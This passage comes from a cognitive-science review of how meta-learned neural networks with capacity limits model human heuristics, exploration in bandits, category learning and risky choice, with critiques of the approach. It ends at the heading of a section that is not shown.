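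Support for the three predictions is therefore uneven. The evidence that people weighted cues equally is strong and agrees with the earlier finding by Newell and colleagues. But equal weighting loses little accuracy when the cues' directions are known, and Parpart's extreme priors also lead to it, so the result is only weak evidence that description length is the reason. The single-cue result is better evidence for that explanation, because a penalty for looking up cues does not predict it when all the numbers are visible. Reading and weighing eight numbers also takes some effort, though, and a penalty for that effort might produce the same behaviour. The 2023 article by Binz and colleagues credits meta-learned models with discovering heuristic strategies "used by people", and these two experiments support that phrase, with the reservations above about the first.

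### Adding a mental load

Binz and colleagues suggest giving people a second mental task, but earlier experiments with such tasks had mixed results. In one version of the stock market game, take-the-best paid slightly better than a weighted sum, and the cues were on the screen. Half of the participants also had to count how often the number nine appeared in a stream of digits. Bröder and Newell report that 60 per cent of the people without this extra task used take-the-best, but only 26 per cent of those with it. When people had to recall the cues from memory, extra tasks made take-the-best more common.

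Bröder and Newell conclude that combining a few visible cues takes little effort, and that working out which strategy suits the situation is the hard part. Two of their other findings support this. Participants who used take-the-best where it worked well scored slightly higher on intelligence tests than those who did not. And people who had settled into a strategy chose much faster than at the start, even if the strategy combined several cues. Bröder and Newell caution that these experiments involved at most three options and six cues, nearly all yes-or-no, so combining cues might take more effort in harder tasks.

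The drop in take-the-best use from 60 to 26 per cent under load does not necessarily count against BMI, although it seems to conflict with the idea that scarce capacity makes people simplify. The participants who did not use take-the-best were grouped into a broad class of strategies that combine cues, which includes equal weighting, another simple rule. Some participants under load may therefore have switched from one simple rule to another. It is also unclear whether counting digits makes a strategy harder to store, which is what β measures, or only harder to carry out.

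An informative test of BMI would add a cognitive load to the alien contest, telling some participants the ranking of the attributes and others their directions. If load acts like a higher β, people who know the ranking should rely more heavily on the first attribute, while people who know the directions should weight the attributes more equally. A general loss of attention would not easily explain these opposite changes, because it would make both groups' choices more random.

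## Fits to human data on exploration, categories and risky choice

Researchers have also compared networks with the choices people made in older experiments run for other purposes. Some studies varied the network's capacity and trained it on tasks from the experiment itself. Others set no limit on capacity and changed the training tasks to resemble everyday problems.

### Two slot machines

In the two-armed bandit, a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. A player who always picks the machine that looks better may never find out that the other one pays more. The best strategy accounts for everything the player might still learn, but it is usually infeasible to calculate, and people depart from it even in simple bandits.

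Samuel Gershman published a widely used data set in 2018, in which 44 people each played 20 bandit games, making ten choices between slot machines in each game. Each machine's average payout came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and an SD of 10, and single payouts varied around that average with an SD of about 3.2.

Suppose a player tries machine A once and wins 6 points. The best estimate of A's average is then 5.5, with an SD of 3.0. The estimate for machine B is still 0, with an SD of 10. The main exploration strategies now lead to different choices:

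| Strategy | Rule | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Value-directed | Prefer the higher estimate, with more random errors when the estimates are close | Usually A (5.5 against 0) |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Add a bonus for uncertainty, here one SD, and take the higher total | B (10.0 against 8.5) |
| Thompson sampling | Draw one random value from the belief about each machine and take the higher | A with probability 0.70 |

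Thompson sampling explores less as the player learns. If machine A has paid an average of 6 and the other machine 0 after four tries of each, it picks machine A more than 99 per cent of the time.

Gershman combined the three strategies in one formula:

P(A) = Φ( w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU ).

V is the difference between the two estimates, RU is the difference between their SDs, and TU is the SD of the two beliefs combined. Pure Thompson sampling has the coefficients 0, 0 and 1. A researcher can fit the formula to a person's or network's choices and infer the strategy from the coefficients.

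### Exploration under a capacity limit

Binz and Endres trained recurrent networks on these bandits with a penalty on description length. A stronger penalty has the same effect as less experience, so they labelled each network by an equivalent amount of data, from 256 points for the strongest penalty to 8,192 for the weakest. The most restricted networks relied mainly on the difference in estimated value. As the penalty weakened, the networks earned more reward and their coefficients gradually approached those of an unrestricted network.

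Many of the 44 participants came close to Thompson sampling, while others mixed strategies. The family of networks described 42 of the 44 clearly better than a purely value-directed strategy did. The best-fitting level was 512 for nine people, 1,024 for nine, 4,096 for 20 and 8,192 for six. A level of 2,048 fitted nobody best, and Binz and Endres could not explain why.

The networks also predicted the pooled choices better than Thompson sampling or UCB. The total evidence against Thompson sampling was decisive, but across the 8,800 choices the probability the networks gave to each choice was on average only 0.4 per cent higher. Against UCB, it was 36 per cent higher. The networks could differ from person to person, whereas Thompson sampling and UCB were each applied as a single strategy to everybody.

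Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, capped description length instead of penalising it. Their networks maximised total reward while keeping description length below a fixed limit, which ranged from 1 to 10,000 nats. Up to 100 nats, the networks made noisy, value-directed choices. Above 100 nats, Thompson sampling became steadily more important, and from about 1,000 nats a small uncertainty bonus also appeared. This order makes sense because value-directed choice requires only the average payouts, while the other strategies also require a measure of uncertainty.

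This time the main competing model was Gershman's full formula, which contains all three strategies as special cases. Binz and Schulz compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of misfit that includes a penalty for each fitted parameter, so lower scores are better. The networks scored 5,563 and the formula 6,159. These scores correspond to an average probability of about 0.73 assigned to each participant choice by the networks and about 0.70 by the formula. The networks best described 32 of the 44 participants.

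Some of the networks' better fit may come from their training tasks rather than their capacity limit. A network trained on ten-choice problems can learn to stop exploring towards the end, while Gershman's formula has no term for the number of choices left.

### Patients and adolescents

Researchers cannot ask people to use a strategy with a shorter description, so Binz and Schulz looked at two groups whose capacity might differ from that of healthy adults.

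The first comparison used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player makes 100 choices among four machines. Two high-risk machines always pay 100 points, but occasional penalties mean the player loses an average of 25 points per choice. Two low-risk machines pay only 50 points, but the player gains an average of 25 per choice. In a 1994 study by Antoine Bechara and colleagues, healthy people learned to prefer the low-risk machines. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, kept choosing the high-risk ones and did worse than chance.

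Networks with a long description mostly chose the low-risk machines, and networks with a short enough description mostly chose the high-risk ones. Binz and Schulz explain that the steady wins are easier to learn about than the erratic penalties. A player who tracked only the wins would compare 100 with 50 and choose the wrong machines. This explains performance below chance, whereas more random choices would not. But the participants were given only one such task, so the researchers had to invent a population of similar bandits for training. The comparison with human data also covers only the direction of the effect.

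The second comparison used data from 147 people aged 12 to 28, whom Leah Somerville and colleagues tested in 2017. The experimenters dictated the first four choices in each bandit, and the player then had either one or six free choices. Exploring is more valuable when six choices remain. Somerville's team measured two kinds of exploration on the first free choice. Directed exploration meant picking the machine the player had seen less often. Random exploration meant picking the machine with the lower average when the player had seen both equally often. People did more of both when they had six choices left. The increase in directed exploration was larger in older participants, while the increase in random exploration did not change with age.

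Networks with longer descriptions showed the same pattern as older participants, but the effect was only about half as large. Binz and Schulz suspected that people expect noisier rewards than the experiment gave them. When they retrained the networks with 50 per cent more noise, the effect grew but was still smaller than in the participants. Part of the age difference thus depended on the assumed environment.

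Age also confounds capacity with experience, because a 25-year-old has made many more decisions than a 13-year-old. Brain damage in adulthood is a better test in this respect because it doesn't change past experience. But the damaged region may have a specific role in evaluating outcomes, so the patients may not have lost general storage capacity.

### Realistic categories

Earlier networks had trained on tasks that researchers wrote as mathematical formulas. Real data sets would be more realistic, but there are too few of them for meta-learning. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) instead generated category-learning tasks with a large language model, a network trained to predict text from large amounts of writing. They used Anthropic's Claude 2, which first generated names for the features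 and categories, such as sodium, fat and protein as features of healthy and unhealthy foods. It then generated numbers and labels for individual foods. The researchers collected roughly 10,000 tasks for each number of features (three, four or six).

A simple statistical classifier reached about 75 per cent accuracy on both the generated tasks and the 28 real classification data sets used for comparison, but almost 100 per cent on tasks written from formulas. In both the generated tasks and the real data sets, features were often correlated, and a few carried most of the information.

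Jagadish and colleagues then trained a transformer, a type of network that can draw on all earlier items in a sequence at once, and called the result ecologically rational meta-learned inference (ERMI). Training did not penalize description length. The main control was the same network trained on tasks generated from a formula, in which a straight boundary always separated the categories.

The first test was a 1961 experiment by Roger Shepard and colleagues, in which people learn to sort eight objects that differ in shape, size and colour. In Type 1 problems, one feature decides the category. In Type 2, a combination of two features decides it. For example, black triangles and white squares form one category, and all other objects form the other. Types 3 to 5 combine a rule with exceptions, and in Type 6 the learner has to memorise every object. The table gives average error rates, in per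 cent, for people in a later replication and for simulations.

| Learner | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Type 5 | Type 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 20.5 |
| ERMI | 5.9 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 11.7 |
| Control network | 6.9 | 40.9 | 24.0 | 14.3 | 28.8 | 42.0 |

ERMI fit people's learning curves much better than the control did, with a mean squared error of 0.03 against 0.26. But it matched the human order of difficulty only for the easiest and hardest types. People find Type 2 clearly easier than Types 3 to 5, whereas all four were about equally hard for ERMI. The control was also a weak comparison on Type 2, because no straight boundary can separate those categories. A network trained on tasks with curved boundaries also did badly on Type 2, with 34 per cent errors, so curved boundaries alone do not explain ERMI's success.

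The researchers then fitted the models to individual choices and estimated the share of the population that each model would describe best. For 96 adults who learned Types 1 to 4, ERMI's share was 0.43, almost the same as the 0.41 for John Anderson's 1991 rational model of categorisation. In a second experiment, 60 people sorted 14 items with six features. ERMI had the largest share, at 0.32. An exemplar model, which compares each new item with remembered examples, came next at 0.24.

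People first compare items with a typical member of each category, and later rely more on remembered examples. ERMI also made this shift, but much faster. Remembered examples described its choices better than typical members did from the second block of trials, while people took more than five blocks to reach that point. In a third experiment, ERMI sorted most new items as people do, but it needed only two blocks of training, while people needed at least 16. Jagadish and colleagues suggested that limiting computational resources might close part of this gap.

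Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2025) later tested the idea in *Bounded Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference Explains Human Category Learning* by training a network of limited capacity on the generated tasks. The network predicted people's choices better than eight other models in two category-learning experiments, and accounted much better for how difficult people found the problems and how quickly they learned. Realistic tasks seem to explain much of what people find easy or hard in these experiments, and limited capacity helps explain why they learn slowly.

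### Lines and paired choices

*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) extended ERMI to 15 experiments, again without a capacity limit. One group tested function learning, in which people see pairs of numbers and predict one from the other. People tend to expect a rising straight line through zero. About 75 per cent of the functions Claude 2 generated were straight lines, and most of these rose from near zero, as in real data sets.

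The trained network had the same expectation. When people learned the line y = 2.2x + 30 from values of x between 30 and 70, their predictions for smaller x were too low, as if the line should reach zero, and so were the network's. In another experiment, 177 people drew curves through scatter plots. The network's squared error in predicting these curves was 0.017 where the dots filled the graph and 0.022 where people had to continue beyond them. A control network trained on a hand-written mixture of functions had errors of 0.026 and 0.042. That mixture also strongly favoured rising lines, so the improvement came from finer details of the generated tasks.

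The study then returned to paired choice. Jagadish and colleagues generated about 7,000 tasks for each of the three environments in the BMI simulations. They measured how unequal the network's cue weights were on the tenth trial of tasks from the original experiments:

| Environment | Gini coefficient | Label given by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Known ranking | 0.34 | One-reason strategy |
| Known directions | 0.07 | Equal weighting |
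| Neither | 0.18 | Weighted combination |

The second label fits, but the first is too strong. A single-cue rule with four cues has a coefficient of 0.75, and even the weighted sum in the film example has a coefficient of 0.37. On average, the network weighted the cues unequally but did not rely on just one. In the BMI simulations, only the limited network stayed close to 0.75.

The generated tasks were also a weak test of what happens when the ranking of the cues is known. The first cue was the most important in 52 per cent of the tasks that were meant to have ranked cues, compared with 44 per cent of the tasks whose prompt did not mention a ranking. Training on such tasks would do little to teach a network to ignore the other three cues.

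ERMI predicted human choices well in the two experiments that gave participants no information about the cues' ranking or directions. It was the best model for an estimated 73 per cent of the population with two cues and 63 per cent with four. The other models were the single-cue rule, equal weighting, a simple neural network and an unrestricted meta-learned model. The comparison left out BMI with its capacity limit, which Binz and colleagues had found to be the best model for more people than any other in the same data. It also left out the two experiments in which people had used heuristics. Because of these omissions, the comparison cannot show whether realistic tasks explain those heuristics better than limited capacity does.

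### Arithmetic and risky choice

The standard way to value a gamble is by its expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. A 40 per cent chance of $100 is worth $40. A delayed payoff is instead multiplied by a discount factor for each year of delay. With a factor of 0.85, $100 in two years is worth about $72 now. People deviate from both calculations in regular ways. They give small probabilities too much weight, feel losses more than equal gains, and strongly prefer immediate rewards.

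Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, asked whether training on the arithmetic alone could produce such patterns. They trained a small transformer with about 10 million weights on a million equations, such as 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 30 = 56, and used no data on human choices. In the realistic version of the training data, probabilities near 0 and 1 were common, as they are in English phrases about chance, and small sums were more common than large ones, as in payments from British bank accounts. In the uniform version, all probabilities and sums were equally common.

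Zhu and colleagues gave the network the arithmetic for each problem and recorded its internal activity for option A, option B and the difference between them, 320 numbers in each case. The network did not itself choose between gambles. Instead, they fitted a regression to predict from these numbers how many people chose each option. The table shows the share of variation in human choices that the regression explained on problems held back from fitting. The two largest data sets contain about 13,000 gambling problems and 10,000 problems with delayed payoffs.

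| Source of the predictors | Gambles | Delayed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 33.1% | 50.4% |
| Realistic numbers, scrambled answers | 38.5% | 68.3% |
| Uniform numbers, correct answers | 56.4% | 81.5% |
| Realistic numbers, correct answers | 57.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3, a general language model with 70 billion weights | 54.0% | 89.9% |
| Network fitted directly to human choices | 62.3% | 84.9% |

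Most of the improvement came from learning correct arithmetic. Realistic numbers added only one or two percentage points over uniform ones.

Training on realistic numbers mattered more for the shape of the network's internal scales. Zhu and colleagues reduced the network's activity for each probability to a single number and fitted the curve that prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, uses for people. On the fitted curve, a probability of 5 per cent is treated as about 14 per cent, and one of 90 per cent as about 68 per cent. The curve's main parameter was 0.58, close to the human estimate of 0.61. The scale for losses was also 1.4 times as steep as the scale for gains, compared with the usual human estimate of about 2.25 times. Networks trained on uniform numbers showed fewer of these distortions.

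Despite these distortions, choosing by the network's answers would almost always mean choosing the option with the higher expected value, because it gave the correct expected value with an average probability of 0.98 on realistic problems. The human pattern appears only after the regression is fitted to human data. With no problems held out for testing, the regression explained 71 per cent of the variation for gambles and prospect theory explained 52 per cent, but the regression had up to 960 predictors, while prospect theory has only a handful of adjustable parameters.

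Zhu and colleagues also tested smaller networks. The explained variation for gambles fell from 57.7 to 54.7 per cent with 1 million weights, and to 30.6 per cent with 30,000. Cutting the training set from a million equations to 10,000 made no difference to the largest network. The smaller networks therefore predicted people less well, which counts against a simple version of the capacity account, in which any smaller network behaves more like a person. The result is weaker evidence about a penalty on description length, because the smallest network also gave the regression only 48 predictors.

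### Capacity or training tasks

If realistic training tasks alone reproduce an effect, a capacity limit is not needed to explain it. For some effects, researchers have varied both capacity and training tasks, though rarely in the same study:

| Effect in people | Capacity varied | Training tasks varied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting with known directions | Yes | Yes | Generated tasks are enough |
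| Single-cue rule with known ranking | Yes | Yes, but weakly | Only the limited network relies on one cue |
| Difficulty and speed of category learning | Yes | Yes | Generated tasks explain part, and a limit improves the match |
| Choices between gambles | Network size only | Yes | Smaller networks predict people worse |
| More directed exploration with age | Yes | Reward noise only | Both affect the size of the effect |
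| High-risk choices after brain damage | Yes | No | A limit is enough |
| Expecting rising lines through zero | No | Yes | Generated tasks are enough |

The single-cue rule is the strongest evidence for a capacity limit, and equal weighting is the weakest, because a network without a limit still weighted the cues almost equally after nine rounds of feedback.

Even where generated tasks are enough to fit the human data, limited capacity may have had an indirect influence. Claude 2 learned from human writing, which Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge may already reflect people's limits. If people write mostly about simple relationships because these are easy to grasp, a language model will generate too many of them. Comparison with real data sets only partly addresses this worry, because people also decide what to measure. ERMI is also a fairly small network, although its capacity was not deliberately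 limited.

A study could separate the two causes by training networks on both realistic and formula-written tasks, at several values of β, and comparing them all on the same human choices. Those choices would have to include data from the experiments with known ranking and known directions, where the heuristics appeared. Each model should also have its own adjustable noise level, so that a model with high β doesn't fit better just because it reproduces careless answers.

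The same design would work with people. In the alien contest with ranked attributes, one group could practise on tasks where the first attribute matters far more than the rest, and another on tasks where importance declines gradually. Half of each group would then take the final test while also doing a memory task. If experience determines the strategy, the two practice groups should differ with or without the memory task. If capacity determines it, the memory task should make both groups rely more on the first attribute, especially the group that had learned to use the others. The practice would have to be long, because participants in the original contest did not improve from one task to the next over 30 tasks.

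## What a network that matches people does and does not explain

Explaining a human heuristic by the network that matches it takes more than the match itself. For the viewer who picks the film with the higher rating and ignores the other cues, the argument has five steps:

1. People have long faced choices like those in the training tasks.
2. It is costly for people to store a complicated strategy.
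3. For those tasks and that cost, the single-cue rule is the best strategy.
4. People who know the ranking of the cues use the single-cue rule.
5. Therefore, people use the rule because it is the best strategy.

The alien contest tested which strategy people use. The claims about tasks, resource use and the best strategy need separate support. Even if they are all true, they do not prove that people use the rule because it best balances accuracy and resource use. A viewer might have copied the rule from a friend, and it might just happen to be the best one. The explanation also requires some process, such as evolution or practice, that favoured the rule for that balance.

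Much of the debate about these claims appeared in 2024 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which published 22 commentaries on the 2023 article by Binz and colleagues. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues replied to the critics in *Meta-learning* (2024).

### What justifies the training tasks

According to the 2023 article, one advantage of meta-learning is that researchers need only examples of tasks, not a formula for a prior. In a commentary, Calderan and Visalli objected that trained networks have priors too, because somebody chooses the examples, and asked what justifies the choice. Binz and colleagues agreed that the networks have priors, but replied that examples are much easier to obtain than a formula. Researchers can collect examples from real environments, or ask people to produce examples of what they expect.

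Kumar and colleagues studied people and networks playing a game in which the player uncovers the red tiles on a grid of 49 while avoiding the blue ones. People found the game easier when the red tiles followed a simple pattern, but networks did better when they did not, even when the networks had trained only on simple patterns. According to the 2023 article by Binz and colleagues, the networks became more like people once they were also trained to reproduce people's verbal descriptions of the tasks. Training on suitable tasks alone therefore did not produce a human-like learner.

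If a network is trained on people's own expectations, a match would show that people act sensibly given their beliefs, which is weaker than showing that their rules suit the world. Suppose people wrongly believe that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads. A network trained on sequences that people find typical will learn the same mistake, and its strategy will suit coins that behave as people expect rather than real coins.

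In *Probabilistic Programming versus Meta-Learning as Models of Cognition*, Ong, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer models with explicit assumptions. In a probabilistic program, the researcher writes out how the data arise, including the random steps, and the computer works backwards from the data to their likely causes. A program for film choices might draw four cue weights, sort them by size, add up the weighted cues and add noise. A network trained on a large database of real choices might learn to rely on the first cue, but the researcher would not know which feature of the database was responsible. Ong and colleagues therefore see having to specify the problem as an advantage.

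Binz and colleagues answered that researchers can do the same with meta-learning by defining a distribution of tasks, training a network on samples from it, and comparing networks that embody different assumptions. The BMI simulations did this with three environments. But a researcher who defines the tasks with a formula gives up the advantage of needing only examples, so this reply and the one to Calderan and Visalli do not both apply to the same study.

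The length of a task is also part of the environment. Lange and Sprekeler trained agents with different lifetimes and found that learning did not always help. The best agents with short lifetimes went for small rewards that were easy to find, and only those with long lifetimes spent time exploring. So an agent may follow a simple fixed rule because it has too little time to benefit from learning, even if it has unused capacity. The BMI networks had ten choices per task, and nobody knows how many similar choices a person typically makes before the circumstances change.

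### How much an adjustable cost can accommodate

The insect example shows how easily a researcher can explain an answer by adjusting a limit. The best forecast for the fourth insect was 13.8 centimetres, and someone who ignored the measured insects would say 10. If a person says 12, a researcher can explain this by assuming that the person's memory adds noise with an SD of 5.2 centimetres to each length. The researcher could explain any other answer between 10 and 13.8 by choosing a different amount of noise, so an answer of 12 does not show that the person's memory is noisy, or that the person made the best use of it.

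A researcher can test the explanation by keeping the fitted value and changing the task. With the same noisy memory but 12 measured insects, again averaging 14.3 centimetres, the best forecast rises to 13.4. If the person still says 12, the explanation is wrong.

The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev made a similar objection to resource-rational analysis in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths. He approves of the method. Healthy adults sprint when asked to run 60 metres and jog when asked to run 1,000, and knowing how quickly muscles tire helps explain why. But it doesn't follow that anyone jogs at the best possible pace. Rahnev thinks Lieder and Griffiths sometimes go from using optimal strategies as a tool for studying people to claiming that people's strategies are close to optimal. Researchers following the method try different limits until one fits, and for most laboratory tasks it is not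 hard to find one that makes behaviour look rational.

In one of Rahnev's examples, people give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter has told them. The same choices could come from deciding optimally with a distorted sense of probability or from deciding badly with a less distorted one. He concludes that claims about human rationality need models with no adjustable settings, and that researchers should test any newly proposed limit on independent data.

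BMI partly meets this standard. The predicted switch from one cue to equal weighting came from networks trained at a single value, β = 0.01, which was not fitted to anyone. The comparisons of individual people, however, relied on a fitted β. A stricter test would estimate a person's β from choices with a known ranking and use the same value to predict that person's choices with known directions. The researchers also chose what to penalize. If penalizing description length had not produced the heuristics, they could have tried penalizing time or the number of hidden units.

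Ramadan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, looked for the limits in people before imposing them on networks. Their participants had to work out which of the four exits of an H-shaped maze an invisible ball had reached. One click sounded when the ball entered the left or right arm, another when it turned up or down, and a third when it reached the exit. The arms differed in length, so the times between clicks gave clues about the route. The best strategy is to compare all four complete routes at once. The 47 participants' choices instead fitted a model in which a person first decides between left and right, then between up and down, and revises the first decision if the second interval suits neither remaining exit.

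Ramadan and colleagues measured how accurately each person judged time in a simpler maze with only two arms, and applied that value to the main task. Further experiments suggested that people had trouble processing several streams of evidence in parallel, had a limited ability to reconsider an earlier decision, and remembered the intervals imprecisely. The researchers then trained recurrent networks on the main task under different combinations of these three limits. Networks without limits found the optimal strategy, which differed substantially from what people did, and only networks with all three limits behaved like people.

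This is better evidence for a resource explanation than a limit chosen because it fits the data. The test still involved an adjustable setting, because the model of people's strategy included a fitted amount of memory noise. No comparable measurement exists for description length. The closest evidence is the correlation between β and response time in the alien contest, which careless answering could also produce.

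### Whether training finds the best network

To show that a rule is the best for a given description length, researchers would have to show that no other network does better at that length. Binz and colleagues chose a gated recurrent network because such networks are known to work well in many domains. They add that recurrent networks of unlimited width can in theory carry out any computation. Neither point shows that this architecture performs best when its description must be short.

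Architecture can change what a network learns. Binz and colleagues cite a study by Chan and colleagues in which transformers acquired in-context learning from data with certain statistical properties, while recurrent networks did not. They also cite two vision studies in which networks' resemblance to people depended much more on the training data than on the architecture. Nobody knows which of these findings applies better to paired choices.

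Training can also miss the best solution that an architecture allows. Binz and colleagues (2023) mention published cases where meta-learning failed to find the Bayesian optimum, and they call checking trained networks an open problem. They suggest comparing the networks with other approximate methods, and note that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. This helps less when training penalizes description length, because there is no known optimum to check against. Researchers could train several architectures under the same penalty from many random starting points. If all the networks learned the single-cue rule, poor training would be a less likely explanation for it.

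Grant (2024), in *The meta-learning toolkit needs stronger constraints*, wants a tighter link between networks and optimal inference. She cites a result she and her colleagues derived in 2018 for a different kind of meta-learning, in which the slow process learns a good set of starting weights and the network adapts to each new task by changing its weights in a few small steps. In the insect example, suppose a learner starts from a forecast of 10 centimetres and, on each step, closes half of the remaining gap to 14.3, the average of the three measured insects. Its forecast rises to 12.2, then 13.2, and after the third step reaches 13.8, the Bayesian answer. The starting point corresponds to the prior mean, and stopping after three steps corresponds to the prior's strength, so a researcher can state exactly what the learner assumes.

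Grant acknowledges that she and her colleagues relaxed this link in later work on learning the syllables of a language. The result also applies to Bayesian inference without a penalty on description length, so it would not show whether BMI has found the best heuristic.

Suppose a network that combines two cues performs better than the one that matches people, while using the same resources. People who use only one cue would then be matching a flawed solution, so the match would count against the claim that people use the best strategy.

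### Who does the optimising

Gigerenzer's school has a more basic objection to explaining heuristics as optimal under constraints. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, consider the rule that people should stop looking for information as soon as the effort of further search outweighs its benefit. To apply the rule, a person must estimate the benefit of information they have not yet seen. In the film example, a viewer who has checked the rating has three cues left. Each may favour film A, film B or neither, so there are 27 possible sets of findings to weigh up. Looking up the three cues would be less work. Todd and Gigerenzer therefore argue that optimising under constraints can take even more knowledge and computation than optimising without them, and that it again assumes the unlimited mind it was supposed to replace.

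Binz and colleagues reply that the optimising in BMI happens during meta-learning, on a much longer time scale, for example through evolution. This answers the objection as Todd and Gigerenzer put it, because people don't have to work out the best rule while choosing a film.

But the reply replaces one assumption with another, that evolution or experience has already provided the training. The BMI networks trained on 320 million choices. Someone who compared two options 100 times a day for 20 years would make 730,000. People may learn more from each choice than a network does, and evolution may have supplied the rest, but these are only suggestions. Binz and colleagues leave the question open and point out that other theories of heuristics have the same gap. In their response to the commentaries, Binz and colleagues say that they use meta-learning as a tool for building models and make no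 claims about how people acquire their learning abilities.

That position is reasonable for a modeller, but it weakens the claim that people use the single-cue rule because of its balance of accuracy and effort. Evolution and practice can also preserve a rule that merely works well enough. If the rule is slightly worse than the best strategy, people may never be under enough pressure to replace it. To establish the causal claim, researchers would have to observe people acquiring the rule. For instance, they could follow children or novices over months and check whether the learners drop more demanding strategies in the order that BMI predicts as β rises.

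### What could count against the account

Vriens, Horan and colleagues (2024) write in *The reinforcement metalearner as a biologically plausible meta-learning framework* that meta-learned networks are hard to interpret or prove wrong because they have "immense numbers of free parameters". They recommend fixing a model's structure in advance to resemble known brain circuits and letting it learn only a few control settings. Their model imitates the interaction between the medial prefrontal cortex and two small brain regions that release dopamine and norepinephrine. When rewards fall, the model boosts the release of these chemicals, which improves performance but incurs a penalty, and it learns how large a boost is worth the penalty. They say that this yields testable predictions about behaviour, brain activity and chemical release.

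Binz and colleagues reject the charge about free parameters because training sets a network's weights to perform well on the tasks, not to match human data. They are right about this, since β is the only setting in BMI that researchers fit to a person's choices. They add that researchers can compare any single trained network with rival models and reject it if it does worse. They agree that the framework as a whole is harder to refute, and say that a framework should generate useful theories.

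This defence separates a particular model from the general claim that people make good use of limited resources. When a model fails, researchers can change the tasks, the cost or the architecture and keep the general claim. Binz and Schulz did something like this when they retrained their exploration networks with noisier rewards to get closer to the human age effect. Each change may be sensible, but if researchers may always make another, no result will count against the general claim, and a good match will do little to support it.

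Grant proposes limiting this freedom with evidence other than the behaviour a model is meant to explain. A network that matches people's choices should also be consistent with brain recordings and able to handle the tasks people meet in daily life. Binz and colleagues welcome this because it gives researchers more grounds for rejecting a model. BMI has not been tested this way. Researchers could compare its hidden units with brain activity while people choose between aliens. People who rely on one attribute should show little trace of the others in the activity that guides their choice.

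### Networks fitted directly to choices

A network can also match people without learning to do a task well. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to predict what an individual animal or person would choose next, whether or not that choice was a good one. The networks received the subject's last action, its outcome and the reward, and output a probability for each possible action.

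For animals, the networks needed only one to four hidden units, compared with 128 in BMI. A network with one or two units has about 40 to 80 parameters, while the classical models of the same behaviour have two to ten. To keep this flexibility from giving the networks an unfair advantage, the researchers divided each data set into ten blocks of trials. They fitted the models and chose their settings on nine blocks, tested them on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every block. The table lists the network sizes that predicted held-out choices best, or about as well as any other.

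| Task | Subjects | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Two options whose chances of reward sometimes swap | 2 monkeys | 2 |
| Two-step task | 4 rats | 2 |
| Two-step task in which the transitions also change | 17 mice | 4 |
| Three options whose chances of reward change | 1,010 people | 5–20 |
| Four options whose rewards drift | 918 people | 5–20 |
| Original two-step task | 1,961 people | 5–20 |

Ji-An and colleagues compared the networks with more than 30 classical models on the animal tasks and more than ten on the human ones. A network always predicted choices better than any classical model that tracked the same number of changing quantities. On the animal tasks, the networks also predicted choices better than ideal Bayesian observers with full knowledge of the task, which shows that the animals were not choosing optimally.

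The method needs a lot of data. A network fitted to one subject overtook the classical models only after 500 to 3,000 trials, and each person had completed only 150 to 200. The researchers therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a small network for each person to reproduce the large network's choice probabilities. For one representative mouse, this cut the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. Each person's small network therefore partly reflects patterns in other people's choices.

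Because the networks are so small, the researchers could plot how each outcome changed their state, and they found strategies that earlier models had missed, including one for unrewarded choices. Suppose a monkey values option A at 0.8 and option B at 0.4, then picks option A several times without reward. In a conventional model, the value of option A drifts towards zero. If it halves each time, it falls to 0.4 and then 0.2, so the monkey now prefers option B. In the fitted networks, the value of option A drifted towards the value of option B instead. If it closes half of the gap each time, it falls to 0.6, then 0.5, then 0.45. The monkey becomes indifferent between the options but never prefers option B. When the researchers added this drift towards the other option's value, a kind of forgetting, to a classical model, it predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the two-unit network.

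The fitted network cannot be used to tell whether this forgetting is a good use of limited resources, because it would have reproduced a foolish habit, such as always choosing the option on the left, equally well. There is some evidence that another newly found pattern is beneficial. In the two-step task, some rats and mice became more indifferent between the options after a reward that followed a rare transition, and animals that did this more strongly also performed better (correlation 0.62). But this correlation does not show that the pattern is the best available strategy, or that the animals adopted it for that reason.

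Ji-An and colleagues also trained a network to earn as much reward as possible in the two-step task. It behaved much like a Bayesian learner and differed from the animals, whereas the network that matched the animals had not learned to earn rewards. The comparison does not rule out a resource explanation, because the researchers did not penalize the reward-earning network's capacity. A restricted version might have come closer to the animals.

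A match between people and BMI is therefore some evidence of optimality, which a match with a fitted network is not, because BMI learned its strategies from tasks rather than from human choices. How strong that evidence is depends on the claims about environment, cost and training examined above. Fitted networks can still help to test BMI, because they estimate how much of a person's behaviour is predictable. If a small network fitted to the choices from the alien contest predicted new choices no better than BMI, little predictable behaviour would be left for BMI to explain. If it did much better, researchers could examine the strategy it had found and ask whether any plausible limit would produce it.

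The number of hidden units needed to fit people's choices offers a further test. Following the single-cue rule requires tracking little more than the weight of one cue, while learning a separate weight for each of four cues requires tracking at least four numbers. Networks fitted to people who know the ranking should therefore need fewer units than networks fitted to people who have no information about the cues. This difference would be more informative than a low number alone, since both groups would face the same number of cues and trials. Ji-An and colleagues expect low numbers wherever the task is simple, so a low number would not by itself show that capacity is scarce. With 300 choices per person, the original data are probably too few to fit a separate network to each person, but pooling across participants might make the comparison possible.

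## Controlled tests on artificial agents trained from scratch

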